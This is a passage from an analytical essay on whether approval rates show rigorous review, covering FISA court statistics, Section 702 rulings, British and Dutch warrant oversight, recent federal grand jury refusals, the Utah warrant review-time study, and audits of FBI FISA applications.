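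All of these are guesses about what the government asked for. Stricter judges or a less cautious Justice Department could produce the same numbers. Officials usually know from experience what the court will accept, so a full denial in this count means that they either misjudged the court or applied knowing they might be refused. New methods would make misjudgements more common, so that explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the drafts.

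The total number of applications to the court, across all types, fell 78%, from 1,614 in 2017 to 352 in 2024, while the share granted as proposed rose only from 71% to 76%. The theory of filtering predicts this pattern, but the figures don't show why the government filed fewer applications. Emptywheel notes that the government sometimes moves its surveillance to a different legal power when the court rejects a practice, which would reduce the number of applications without reducing the surveillance.

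The rate changed more between 2024 and 2025. The share of surveillance and search requests granted as proposed fell by 13 percentage points, mainly because the share modified rose from 21% to 32%. The government also made 50 fewer requests. Even if the court would have granted all 50 unchanged, their loss would have lowered the rate only from 74% to 69%, so it can't explain the whole drop.

Stricter rules may have contributed to the rise in modifications. According to ODNI, a law of April 2024 requires applications to disclose information that might clear the target, and officials must certify that the applications are accurate and complete. Judges may be asking for more as a result. But they could also raise the number of modifications by adding a single new reporting duty to every order of a certain kind, without changing the surveillance much.

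In a talk on March 30, 2026, covered by Law360, former presiding judge James Boasberg said that about 20% of applications "are required to be modified before they are approved." That is close to the 21% for 2024 but well below the 32% for 2025, which the Justice Department reported to Congress a month after he spoke. He also gave examples of what judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target will use a computer "as opposed to his wife." If officials answer that question by adding evidence and the order doesn't change, the Administrative Office records no modification, so his percentage leaves out some of the review he described.

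### What a modification is worth

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts lists four kinds of change that count as substantive. The court may:

- add or alter a duty to report back to it;
- change the description of the target, or of the phone line, account or property involved;
- alter the minimization procedures, which limit what an agency may keep and share about Americans;
- shorten the period of surveillance.

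If the judge removes a target altogether and approves the rest, the office records a partial denial instead.

A judge who adds a reporting duty does not shorten the surveillance, but one who removes a target prevents surveillance of that target under that order. The published table combines the four kinds of modification in one total. In emptywheel's view, most modifications add reporting duties or privacy rules.

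In 2025 the court refused, in whole or in part, 18 of the 257 requests (7%), and in 2024 it refused 15 of 307 (5%). These figures give a firmer minimum for how often the court cut back what the government wanted. The true share is probably higher, because some modifications shorten the surveillance or narrow the description of an account. For 2025, it must lie between 7% and 39%.

A reporting duty still has some value because it may help the judge who handles the renewal assess whether the agency kept to its limits. Walton wrote that the court particularly seeks such information when the government has failed to follow an earlier order. How much the duty helps depends on what the judges do with the reports, which the annual figures don't cover.

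### Rulings on whole programmes

Most applications concern one target or a few, but some requests cover a whole programme. Under Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, the government can collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The court receives certifications describing the kinds of intelligence the government wants, and rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what has been collected. The judge reviews the rules, and officials then choose the targets.

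Agencies targeted an estimated 349,823 people under Section 702 in 2025, according to ODNI, compared with 606 under individual orders based on probable cause. The Administrative Office's table counts each Section 702 certification as a single request, so an approval rate that combined certifications with applications for individual orders would give almost no indication of how many people the court had allowed agencies to watch.

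For a short time, nobody outside the government could calculate the approval rate for certifications. The Administrative Office's report for 2024 originally listed three certifications modified by the court but redacted the number the government had submitted, because the Justice Department said it was classified. The office restored the figure in June 2025, after the executive branch stopped treating it as classified.

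The court issued three orders on certifications in 2025, and one was a denial. The resulting approval rate of 67% is far lower than the rate for individual applications, but the denial was narrow. In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking. The government then asked to collect such intelligence under Section 702, and the court refused on February 20, 2025.

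The judge accepted most of the plan (ODNI, 2025) but objected that the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling and searching the data left out a stricter test for information about Americans. By law, such information counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary for an intelligence purpose, while information about a foreigner need only relate to one. The government added this test, and the court approved the amended rules on April 9, 48 days after the refusal.

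If the government had made the same correction to a draft, the Administrative Office would have counted one modification under its rules. Because the court ruled before the correction, there was one denial and then one approval. The two counts look quite different, although the programme would have been the same. The correction may well have mattered more than the refusal of an ordinary application, since it applies whenever the two agencies handle Americans' information under the programme.

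The opposite problem arises with the ruling of March 17, 2026, which would appear in a table as an approval, or at most a modification, even though the court reportedly faulted the agencies' search filters. According to IBTimes UK's summary of a New York Times report, the judge ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Analysts could use them to narrow a broad set of results to one American's messages, and the court considered this a search for that person, which requires written reasons and prior approval.

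Sources disagree about how serious this was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes the FBI's version as a dropdown menu and says officials did not originally think of using it as running a separate search. It adds, based on a report by the staff of a federal privacy watchdog, that the FBI now records each use and restricts it like any other search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, by Jake Laperruque, argues that the filters let agencies search for Americans without logging the searches, auditing them or including them in the annual totals.

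If Laperruque is right, the FBI's near-perfect compliance rate is also in doubt. Eight days after the ruling, the government reported in a fact sheet that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans. A compliance rate covers only the searches that somebody recorded and checked, so searches that analysts made through an unlogged filter could not have lowered it, and the public can't tell how many of those there were.

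The opinion might settle some of this, but the government has kept it secret. The law required officials to publish the opinion or a summary by September 13, 2026. They missed the deadline, and two senators demanded publication in October. EPIC sued to obtain the opinion on November 24. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed the ruling, and no result of the appeal is public.

The approval has become more important since Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, because collection continues only under the March order, which authorised it until March 2027. Refusing a certification might stop an entire programme, so the court has a strong reason to approve it and order corrections instead. We can therefore infer little from the approval about how satisfied the judge was.

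### Outside advisers

The Administrative Office also reports how often the court heard from someone other than the government. In 2024, the FISA court and the court that hears its appeals made seven appointments of outside advisers, called amici, involving five different people. The office counts each appointment separately, so two advisers in one case count as two appointments, as does one adviser who appears in both courts. Even if every appointment had concerned a different request, amici would have been involved in only about 2% of requests.

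This was still more frequent than before. EPIC's count of 29 by the end of 2023 averages between three and four a year, though EPIC may have counted slightly differently. Part of the increase is probably due to the April 2024 law, which requires the court to appoint at least one amicus when it reviews a Section 702 certification, unless the judge finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The courts made no such finding in 2024.

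The government could also filter its requests to avoid facing an opponent. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts therefore reports any case in which the court said it was considering an amicus and the government then dropped the proposal or rewrote it to avoid the new legal question. It found no such cases in 2024.

An amicus took part in the January 2025 case in which the court refused the FBI's surveillance technique. In another case, the court limited what information about Americans the NSA could pass on when officials vet people who want to enter the country. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the court did so after an amicus pointed out the risk, and expresses concern that the limits go too far. Both cases suggest that an opposing argument can affect the court's decision. But judges appoint amici mainly when a request raises a new or difficult question, and they might have refused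 or limited more of those requests than usual even without an amicus.

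## Comparing courts, and what happens when applicants change

Clarke tested his explanation of the FISA court's approval rate by examining the decisions of other officials who hear only one side. Between 1968 and 2012, state and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps, and judges approved 99.93% of them. In the year to September 2008, judges approved 760 of 763 applications for delayed-notice warrants, which allow officers to search a place and tell the owner later. They also granted 527 of 528 requests to extend the delay.

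Outside law enforcement, the rates were somewhat lower. Connecticut judges approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between July 2009 and July 2013. From 1981 to 2013, US patent officials approved 92% of 12,874 requests to re-examine a patent. Such a request must raise a "substantial new question of patentability."

Recent wiretap figures are as lopsided as the old ones. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps and mentions no refusals, though earlier reports did mention them. Judges refused one application and authorised 3,554 in 2014 (infoDOCKET, 2015), and refused none of 4,148 in 2015 (The Washington Times, 2016). Including the two refusals among 3,170 requests in 2016, they refused three of 10,873 applications over three years. That is an approval rate of 99.97%, the same as the one that made the FISA court notorious.

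U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), a news release on the figures, explains that judges have to report every application. But the count leaves out reports that fail the courts' quality checks, so it would miss a refusal in a badly completed report.

The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, though the approval rate was close to 100% in both years. Some of that fall had little to do with judges. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps dropped from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, and the agency said this was because it had cleared a backlog the year before. A drop in requests is therefore weak evidence that a court has become stricter.

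### What one-sided hearings have in common

Clarke's comparison is evidence against explanations that apply only to the FISA court. It can't distinguish filtering from deference, because the police and prosecutors who request wiretaps are also experienced applicants, and wiretap judges, too, hear only from the government.

Restraining orders and patents look like more useful comparisons because the applicants are different. Someone who wants protection from a violent partner may never have applied to a court before, has much to gain and loses little if the judge refuses. If the selection argument is right, such people should bring more doubtful requests than a government agency does, and be refused more often. They are refused more often, but the same gap would appear if the requests were equally good and judges trusted the government more than private citizens.

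Clarke himself warns against relying on these two examples, because the other side can get a hearing later. A later hearing should make a quick approval less risky, so it probably doesn't explain why the rates are lower.

For some orders the judge has almost nothing to decide. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, told Emptywheel that his role was "purely clerical" when the government wanted to record the numbers a phone dials. He checked that a government lawyer had signed the application and that it was in the proper form, without reviewing any evidence. A 100% approval rate for those orders would reflect the law rather than careful applicants or timid judges. Smith added that nobody kept statistics on how often magistrate judges granted, changed or refused the other surveillance orders they handled. Approval rates can't settle whether judges defer. Records of how long judges spend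 on each request, such as those for search warrants in Utah, are a more direct test.

### Reviewers in Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, a minister normally authorises an intrusive warrant, and a judge called a Judicial Commissioner must then approve it before it takes effect. The commissioners refused 13 requests in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). They considered a total of 7,215 requests under the powers for which the office lists both requests considered and refusals, so the approval rate was 99.8%. Eight of the refusals were for warrants to hack phones, computers or other equipment.

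The commissioners also asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases. In most of them, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request, and the commissioner approved it. These requests count as approvals, much as revised drafts do in the Justice Department's figures for the FISA court.

British authorities issued 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, but dividing the 13 refusals by that total would be a mistake, because about 95% of them were for communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. IPCO's own staff rule on most requests for communications data. They made 320,539 decisions in 2024, authorising 291,345 requests, sending 29,129 back for more work and rejecting 65. Their approval rate is 90.9% if returned requests count as not approved, and 99.98% if returned requests are left out.

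In the Netherlands, a minister also approves each request first. A three-member board, the TIB, then rules on whether the minister's approval was lawful. Two members have broad experience as judges or in similar roles, and the third is a technical expert. The board checks whether the surveillance is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. In 2025 the board refused 206 of 4,615 requests, or 4.5%. In 2024 it refused 159 of 4,445, or 3.6%, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*.

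The Dutch board counts a refusal even if the agency later fixes the problem. Agencies amended and resubmitted nearly 70% of the requests it refused in 2025, often with a narrower target, and the board then approved them. That left 60 requests, or 1.3% of the total, which the agencies dropped or the board refused more than once. Renewals count as new requests, and permission usually lasts three months, so one long operation can add four approvals a year.

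| Reviewer | What counts as a refusal | Number | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Judicial Commissioners, 2024 | Final refusal | 13 of 7,215 | 0.2% |
| UK communications data staff, 2024 | Rejection | 65 of 320,539 | 0.02% |
| UK communications data staff, 2024 | Rejection or return for more work | 29,194 of 320,539 | 9.1% |
| Dutch TIB, 2025 | Any refusal | 206 of 4,615 | 4.5% |
| Dutch TIB, 2025 | Refusal that no amendment cured | 60 of 4,615 | 1.3% |

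The counting rule explains much, but not all, of the gap between the Dutch board and the British commissioners. Dutch refusals that stood after every amendment are still about seven times as common as British refusals of any kind.

The age of the two bodies doesn't explain the rest, because IPCO dates from 2017 and the Dutch board works under a law from the same year. Within Britain, though, refusals may have been more common when the system was new. In 2019 the commissioners refused a number of police applications for hacking warrants that each covered a group of targets, according to that year's official report (in the GUARDINT archive). Rejections of communications data requests fell from 244 in 2020, the first full year of that system, to 65 in 2024, although applications rose by 45%.

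Applicants seem to have learned what would pass, but they may only have learned to withdraw requests before they were refused, since withdrawals rose from 3,051 to 8,558. The share of requests that staff sent back for more work fell only from 10.6% to 9.1%. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) also reports few warrant refusals, as in previous years.

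There is better evidence that poorly prepared applicants raised the Dutch refusal rate. The TIB judged that just over 25% of its refusals of requests from the AIVD, the civilian intelligence agency, were avoidable, as were about 15% of those for the MIVD, the military agency. Typical faults were missing information or the absence of a legally required section. The board linked these faults partly to policy choices, mainly at the AIVD, that had reduced internal legal checks.

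Without the avoidable refusals, the refusal rate for 2025 falls to between 3.3% and 3.8%, close to the total rate for 2024. That doesn't prove the weaker checks caused the whole rise, since some of the 2024 refusals were presumably avoidable too. The agencies were also busier, as requests had risen by more than 30% in 2024, according to the board's previous report, TIB (2025).

Other Dutch refusals came from disagreement about the law. The agencies often wanted to watch people or companies they did not consider a threat so they could learn about others they did. The board accepts this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the agencies want. It also refused some plans to collect data in bulk.

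A refusal can be mistaken. In May 2025 the Netherlands' highest administrative court annulled one of the board's refusals because the board had misunderstood how much the minister had permitted and how the agency would cut down the data. Ministers can appeal only refusals of requests made under a temporary law that took effect in July 2024. The board refused three such requests in 2025, and the minister appealed against one, so we know little about how many of the other 203 refusals would have survived an appeal.

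### Grand juries before and after 2025

US federal grand juries are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because the people making the requests changed while the formal standard stayed the same. Prosecutors normally need a grand jury's approval to charge someone with a federal felony. Between 16 and 23 citizens hear the prosecutor's evidence in secret, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. At least 12 must find probable cause to believe the person committed a crime. Lawyers call a refusal a "no bill."

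Grand jury refusals used to be extremely rare. In the 2016 fiscal year, the Justice Department sought felony charges against 69,451 defendants and grand juries refused in six cases, according to The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents*. The government has published no later figure. The highest count in the last ten years of official data was 23 refusals in 2007, in a year with 68,413 cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026).

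Lawfare reports that grand juries refused 11 of 162,000 proposed indictments in 2010. The 162,000 figure is more than twice the totals for 2007 and 2016, so it probably covers more than felony indictments. But by any of these figures, grand juries approved more than 99.9% of requests.

People who worked in the system remember it the same way. John Jones, a federal judge for almost 20 years, told The Conversation that he could not recall a grand jury refusal. Salon also ran the interview, as *"Unprecedented": Trump administration losing credibility with judges and grand juries* (2026). In *No Bill!*, Vance wrote that no grand jury had refused one of her cases in 25 years at the Justice Department.

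In August 2025 President Trump ordered a surge of federal agents and troops in Washington. Within about a month, grand jurors there had refused to indict at least seven times in five cases, Newsday reported. Three of the refusals concerned Sydney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent. Other refusals concerned Sean Dunn, accused of throwing a sandwich at a federal officer, and two people accused of threatening to kill the president.

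Grand juries then began refusing to indict well-known opponents of the administration. In December two grand juries in Virginia, first in Norfolk and then in Alexandria, declined to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, for mortgage fraud. On February 10, 2026, a Washington grand jury rejected charges against six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. The New Republic's *Angry Trump Humiliated as Effort to Prosecute Dems Backfires Again* called the vote unanimous, though that is hard to confirm because the proceedings are secret.

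By September 2026, CREW, a watchdog group, had counted at least 18 cases over a year and a half in which grand jurors refused to indict. Two more followed in Washington in late October. Grand jurors declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her testimony to Congress about the 2021 Capitol riot, according to Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026). Three days later, grand jurors also refused to charge a person accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report.

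Eighteen cases in a year and a half is 12 a year, fewer than the official count for 2007. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the Justice Department counted the old refusals from its own records, while outsiders learn of the new ones from leaks, court papers and the few courts that have begun to announce them. But even if the true number were ten times as high, at 120 a year, and prosecutors still sought about 70,000 indictments a year, the national approval rate would be 99.8%, too small a change for most people to notice from that rate alone.

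### Why grand jurors began to refuse

An increase in cases can't by itself explain the refusals. At the 2016 rate, prosecutors would have had to seek charges against about 58,000 people to meet refusals in five cases, and at the 2007 rate, about 15,000. No prosecutor's office brings that many cases in one city in a month. Prosecutors may still have brought more cases than before. The surge in Washington led to many arrests, and in Los Angeles the chief federal prosecutor sought to indict dozens of people over immigration protests, as Mike Fox of the Cato Institute told Davis Vanguard for *As Grand Juries Say No, a Long-Quiet Safeguard Reemerges* (2026). A rush of cases could have contributed to the refusals by leaving less time to check each one.

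Weaker cases are a better explanation. Hockeimer and Gershel (2026), in *Grand Juries*, argue that the old approval rate was high because prosecutors dropped weak cases themselves. From 2020 to 2023, US attorneys declined 22% to 26% of the cases investigators referred to them. Hockeimer and Gershel add that, according to press reports, political appointees have since bypassed the department's usual reviews in sensitive cases, so grand juries see requests career prosecutors would have turned down. In the worked example's terms, the agency became bolder and the bar stayed the same.

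The Justice Department's own manual supports this reading. Under the manual, prosecutors should bring charges only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A grand jury needs only probable cause, a much lower bar, so a prosecutor who followed the manual should almost never fail to get an indictment. Reason takes the failures as a sign that prosecutors are ignoring the manual.

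The later outcomes for Reid and Dunn also fit. Prosecutors charged both with misdemeanours, which don't need a grand jury's approval, and trial juries acquitted them. This is only modest support, because a trial jury can acquit even when there is probable cause, and the trial jurors came from the same city as the grand jurors.

Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, blames the jurors for refusing to indict. After they refused in one of the cases over threats against the president, she called it "the essence of a politicized jury" in a statement to the Washington Examiner for *Pirro faces grand jury problem*. Her explanation is plausible, because Washington votes overwhelmingly Democratic. Hockeimer and Gershel answer that jurors in Norfolk and Alexandria refused too, but both cities also lean Democratic, so the Virginia refusals are weaker evidence against her explanation than they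 seem.

A stronger point is that judges have also turned the administration down. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* surveys cases in which courts and grand juries rejected the administration's attempts to investigate opponents, journalists and institutions. Judges don't come from the Washington jury pool, and they have to give legal reasons.

Jurors could also apply the old standard but believe prosecutors less. The introduction to Jones's interview in Salon attributes the refusals to the administration's loss of credibility. This is hard to distinguish from a stricter standard, since in both cases the same evidence no longer persuades jurors. A change in applicants can therefore also change how reviewers behave, because a few bad requests may make them doubt the next good one.

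The evidence favours weaker cases as the main cause of the refusals, though distrust probably contributes. Figures on routine drug and gun cases would help test this, because a rise in rejections by Washington grand juries would point to the jurors, while continued near-universal approval would point to the political cases. Most of the refusals that became public were in political cases, but those are also the ones that people leak and reporters cover. If prosecutors have declined a smaller share of referrals since 2024, that would be good evidence that they are screening less carefully.

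Grand juries could evidently refuse to indict all along, so their old approval rate did not prove they were rubber-stamping. But they may still have missed weak cases in earlier years. Many of the recent cases were in the news, and video of the sandwich incident had gone viral before the grand jury met. Jurors in an obscure drug case have only the prosecutor's account to go on, and a FISA judge usually has little more than the government's.

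### Keeping the reviewer or the request the same

Courts usually differ in their applicants, their reviewers and the law they apply. The Dutch figures allow a cleaner comparison, because the same board reviews both intelligence agencies under the same law. When a larger share of the AIVD's refusals are avoidable than of the other agency's, the board is unlikely to be applying a different standard. The agencies may ask for different kinds of surveillance, but a missing section is a fault in either agency's request.

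The Letitia James case is close to the opposite arrangement, in which the same request goes to different reviewers. A grand jury indicted her, but a judge threw out the indictment because the prosecutor who brought it had not been lawfully appointed. Two later grand juries refused the same charges. The case was probably close enough that the outcome depended on who sat on the grand jury, though the prosecutors may also have presented it differently each time.

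Neither kind of comparison is possible for the FISA court. The Justice Department files all of the government's applications there, and it doesn't send the same application to several judges to see whether they agree.

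## Review times and audits of approved requests

Most courts record whether a judge approved a request but not how long the review took. Utah is an exception because police there apply for search warrants through an electronic system that logs each step to the second. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used those logs to time the review of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took less than a minute.

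Review times can show whether a judge had time to read a request, but not whether the request was accurate. Checking accuracy requires comparing approved requests with the underlying records, as the Justice Department's Inspector General did with FISA applications in 2020 and 2021.

### How the Utah study timed the judges

A Utah officer who wants a warrant fills in an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search, and the system alerts the judge on duty. The system logs when the officer submits the affidavit, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides and when the officer serves the warrant. The researchers measured the time from first opening to decision. Some other states may log submissions or decisions, but the time between them includes the wait before the judge opened the request.

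The measured time should be an upper limit on a judge's reading time, because it also includes any changes to the warrant and any interruptions while the document was open. However, some judges reported that the software had kicked them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the timer and made the measured time too short. The researchers found no sign of restarts but admitted that their version of the data probably wouldn't show them.

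The logs contain no text, so de Figueiredo and colleagues also downloaded the approved affidavits from a court database. The database doesn't allow automated downloading, so they had to download the files one at a time, as they explain in an appendix. They then used software to count the words and pick out the passages that set out the facts.

Their main approval rates, 93% on first submission and 98% eventually, leave out applications that officers withdrew. Including the withdrawals lowers both.

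| Requests counted | What counts as approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All first submissions | Approval at the first attempt | 89.9% |
| First submissions on which a judge ruled | Approval at the first attempt | 93.6% |
| All warrants requested | Approval at any attempt | 97.0% |
| Warrants requested, except those finally withdrawn | Approval at any attempt | 98.1% |

Judges had evidently looked at many of the withdrawn applications, although the researchers describe them as ones the judge had not been able to review. In the logs, the median time between a judge first opening one of these applications and the officer withdrawing it was six and a half minutes. Some of these withdrawals may resemble the drafts that the government abandons at the FISA court, so the first and third rows are probably a better guide to how often officers got what they asked for.

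About 70% of the warrants that failed at first passed later, almost the same share as for requests that the Dutch board refuses. One officer submitted the same application 17 times.

Warrant reviews were already quick before electronic warrants. For a study published in 1985, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median time of 2 minutes 12 seconds. In 2018 the Salt Lake Tribune examined 844 Utah warrants from a single month and accused judges of rushing, which prompted the larger study.

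### Could the judges have read what they approved?

The median approved affidavit has 979 words. At the average adult reading speed for non-fiction, about 238 words a minute, it would take just over four minutes to read, but the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. Lawyers probably read legal documents faster, so the researchers also compared the review times with speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. They concluded that judges had skimmed, or not finished, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

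That conclusion depends on the assumed reading speed. At 650 words a minute, a judge needs 90 seconds for the median affidavit, and three-quarters of approvals took longer than that. Judges may also reasonably skip some of the text, since every affidavit contains standard wording and a passage on the officer's training and experience. The statement of facts has a median length of 465 words, which an average reader would finish in just under two minutes. The typical approval therefore took long enough for a judge to read the facts at an ordinary pace, but not the whole document.

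Judges who saw early results suggested other innocent explanations, and the researchers tested them by recalculating the median time for an approval:

- Without warrants for drink-driving blood tests, which mostly follow a form, it rose from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds.
- For first submissions alone, it was 2 minutes 53 seconds.
- Without affidavits that closely matched another one, it fell to about 2 minutes 38 seconds.

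So none of these explains why the typical review was short.

The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. After excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less. The median review took 43 seconds, although the affidavits were no shorter than usual, with a median of 1,008 words. A judge would have to read about 1,400 words a minute to finish the whole document in that time. Even reading only the facts would require about 610 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

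About half of these affidavits closely resembled another in the data, and a judge who has just read one of a batch can reasonably skim the next. That doesn't explain the other roughly 900 approvals. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter without announcing themselves.

The researchers also checked whether judges spent more time on longer affidavits, as they should if they were reading them. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests "a perfunctory reading."

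The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours, but the approvals they kept include one that lasted 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the document open. A few such cases can hide a relationship that holds for most of the other reviews. Median times are much less sensitive to them, and the researchers report medians for affidavits about a single type of crime. The last column below is the median length divided by the median time, a rough measure of pace.

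| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Drugs (31 warrants) | 852 | 2 min 8 s | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

Judges took longer over the kinds of affidavit that tend to be longer, at a fairly steady pace. The researchers instead stress that the times for most categories are close together. But their regression, which controls for the type of warrant, the district and the judge's background, also links length to time, with an extra 600 words adding about a minute. That is a skimming pace, but if judges ignored the text, we wouldn't expect longer affidavits to take them more time.

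The review times suggest that many judges skimmed requests with some attention to their length and type, and that a minority of approvals came too fast for any real reading. The average review time for the whole state hides these fast approvals, and a single approval rate hides them even more.

### Filtering by the police

Short reviews would do little harm if officers sent in only good requests. Officers want quick approvals, so they have reason to learn the standard and write affidavits that are easy to check. In some districts, a prosecutor commonly reviews the draft first. The study's researchers accept that good requests may explain much of the approval rate, but argue that fast review also lets some weak ones through.

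The researchers could not separate the two effects because they had no measure of how many requests deserved refusal. They also had no text for any application that a judge refused or an officer withdrew. Utah's Department of Public Safety told them that it deletes electronic warrants 21 days after submission, and the courts said they did not keep the refused ones. So nobody can check whether the refused requests were weaker than the approved ones, or whether judges refused them for trivial faults.

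The differences between judges are better evidence. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every request while others approved fewer than 80%. Most judges found at least 4% or 5% of requests inadequate, so those who found none were probably treating review as a formality. Máximo Langer endorsed the study's inference in a favourable review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

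The judges may have received different requests, since the researchers could not assign cases at random. The researchers also had to work out from duty rotas which judge had refused a request. Officers told them that they knew which judges to avoid and often held a request back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weakest requests for lenient judges, those judges' approval rates should fall and the strict judges' rates should rise. The real difference in standards would then be larger than the difference in approval rates.

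This also limits what filtering can explain. If officers had known each judge's standard exactly and acted on it, strict and lenient judges alike would have approved nearly everything. The strict judges' refusals suggest that officers either misjudged these judges' standards or couldn't wait for another judge.

The study offers less support for the idea that judges approve requests out of sympathy with the police. Former prosecutors, who should be among the most likely to approve if this were true, had about 30% lower odds of approving a request than other judges, after adjusting for district and date. The researchers suggest that experience with warrants and with later challenges to them may make judges stricter.

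Judges also spent longer on refusals, with a median of nearly seven minutes. The researchers point out that refusals should in theory be quicker, because one missing element justifies refusal, while approval requires checking every element. They infer that judges open a request expecting to approve it. That may be right, but judges also have to give a reason when they refuse, and close cases take longer.

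For more direct evidence, the researchers read 231 randomly chosen approvals, and then 40 of those that had taken a minute or less. They thought most of the 231 were justified but thought several had very weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people, although the affidavit gave no clear reason why DNA would help.

In another fast approval, the judge took 39 seconds to sign a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector." The warrant didn't say whose phone it was or where to find it. The omission was probably harmless, since the officer presumably knew which phone to take, but anyone who read the warrant properly should have noticed it.

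The researchers did not report how many of the 231 failed the legal standard, so their readings don't give a rate of wrongful approvals. The readers were also critics who knew that every warrant in the sample had been approved. A better test would have had readers assess both approved and refused affidavits without knowing the outcomes, but this was impossible because the refused ones were gone.

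Later court proceedings are a poor substitute for such a check. Defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of 7,500 criminal cases in three states and succeeded in 0.69%, according to a study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues. Judges also rarely learn whether the searches they approved turned up anything.

### The Utah judiciary's reply

Utah's judiciary rejected the findings in a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). It said it had raised methodological concerns and identified inaccurate data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. According to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

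KSL NewsRadio described the study's three minutes as an average, but it is a median, which a few very long reviews barely affect. The study's mean is about nine minutes without the 17 longest reviews and nearly 23 minutes with them. A mean of 12 minutes is compatible with half of all reviews taking three minutes or less, so the judiciary's figure doesn't refute the study's main finding.

The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement did not identify the errors. If the clock often restarted mid-review, for example, the shortest approval times would be the least reliable figures in the study. The judiciary could help settle the question by publishing its own median review time and the share of reviews that took less than a minute.

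Even with better records, review time would not be a good target. The researchers warn that a mandatory minimum review time would make officers wait longer without necessarily making judges read more. They prefer audits in which colleagues review a random sample of a judge's decisions.

### Checking FISA applications against the FBI's files

We can infer little about the FISA court from the Utah review times, because FISA judges have more time and a staff lawyer's help, while Utah judges rarely pass affidavits to a clerk. But even a judge who spends days on an application still reads what the applicant chose to write.

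The FBI's main safeguard against factual mistakes is the Woods Procedures, which it adopted in 2001. The agent responsible for an application has to keep a Woods File, with a document supporting each factual claim. A supervisor then has to confirm that the support is there. The judge ordinarily sees the application but not the file.

These safeguards failed in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FISA court approved four successive applications to watch him in 2016 and 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

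That fact mattered because the FBI was using Page's Russian contacts as grounds for suspicion. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two of the four approved applications had not established probable cause.

The Page case was politically charged and might have been exceptional, so the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) audited 29 other applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. All 29 concerned "US persons," a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. In March 2020 the auditors reported that none of the applications had complied with the Woods Procedures.

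The Justice Department then reviewed the same applications and notified the court of 209 errors, about seven per application. It considered four material, meaning roughly that they could have affected the court's decision. The auditors found more than 200 other statements that the Woods File did not adequately support, although the FBI and the department later found support for them elsewhere.

About half of the more than 400 breaches were errors in applications. In the rest, the statements had support, but the supporting documents were missing from the files. An agent who fails to file a document has broken the rule but has not misled the court. The missing documents still matter because a supervisor can't use the file to verify the claim.

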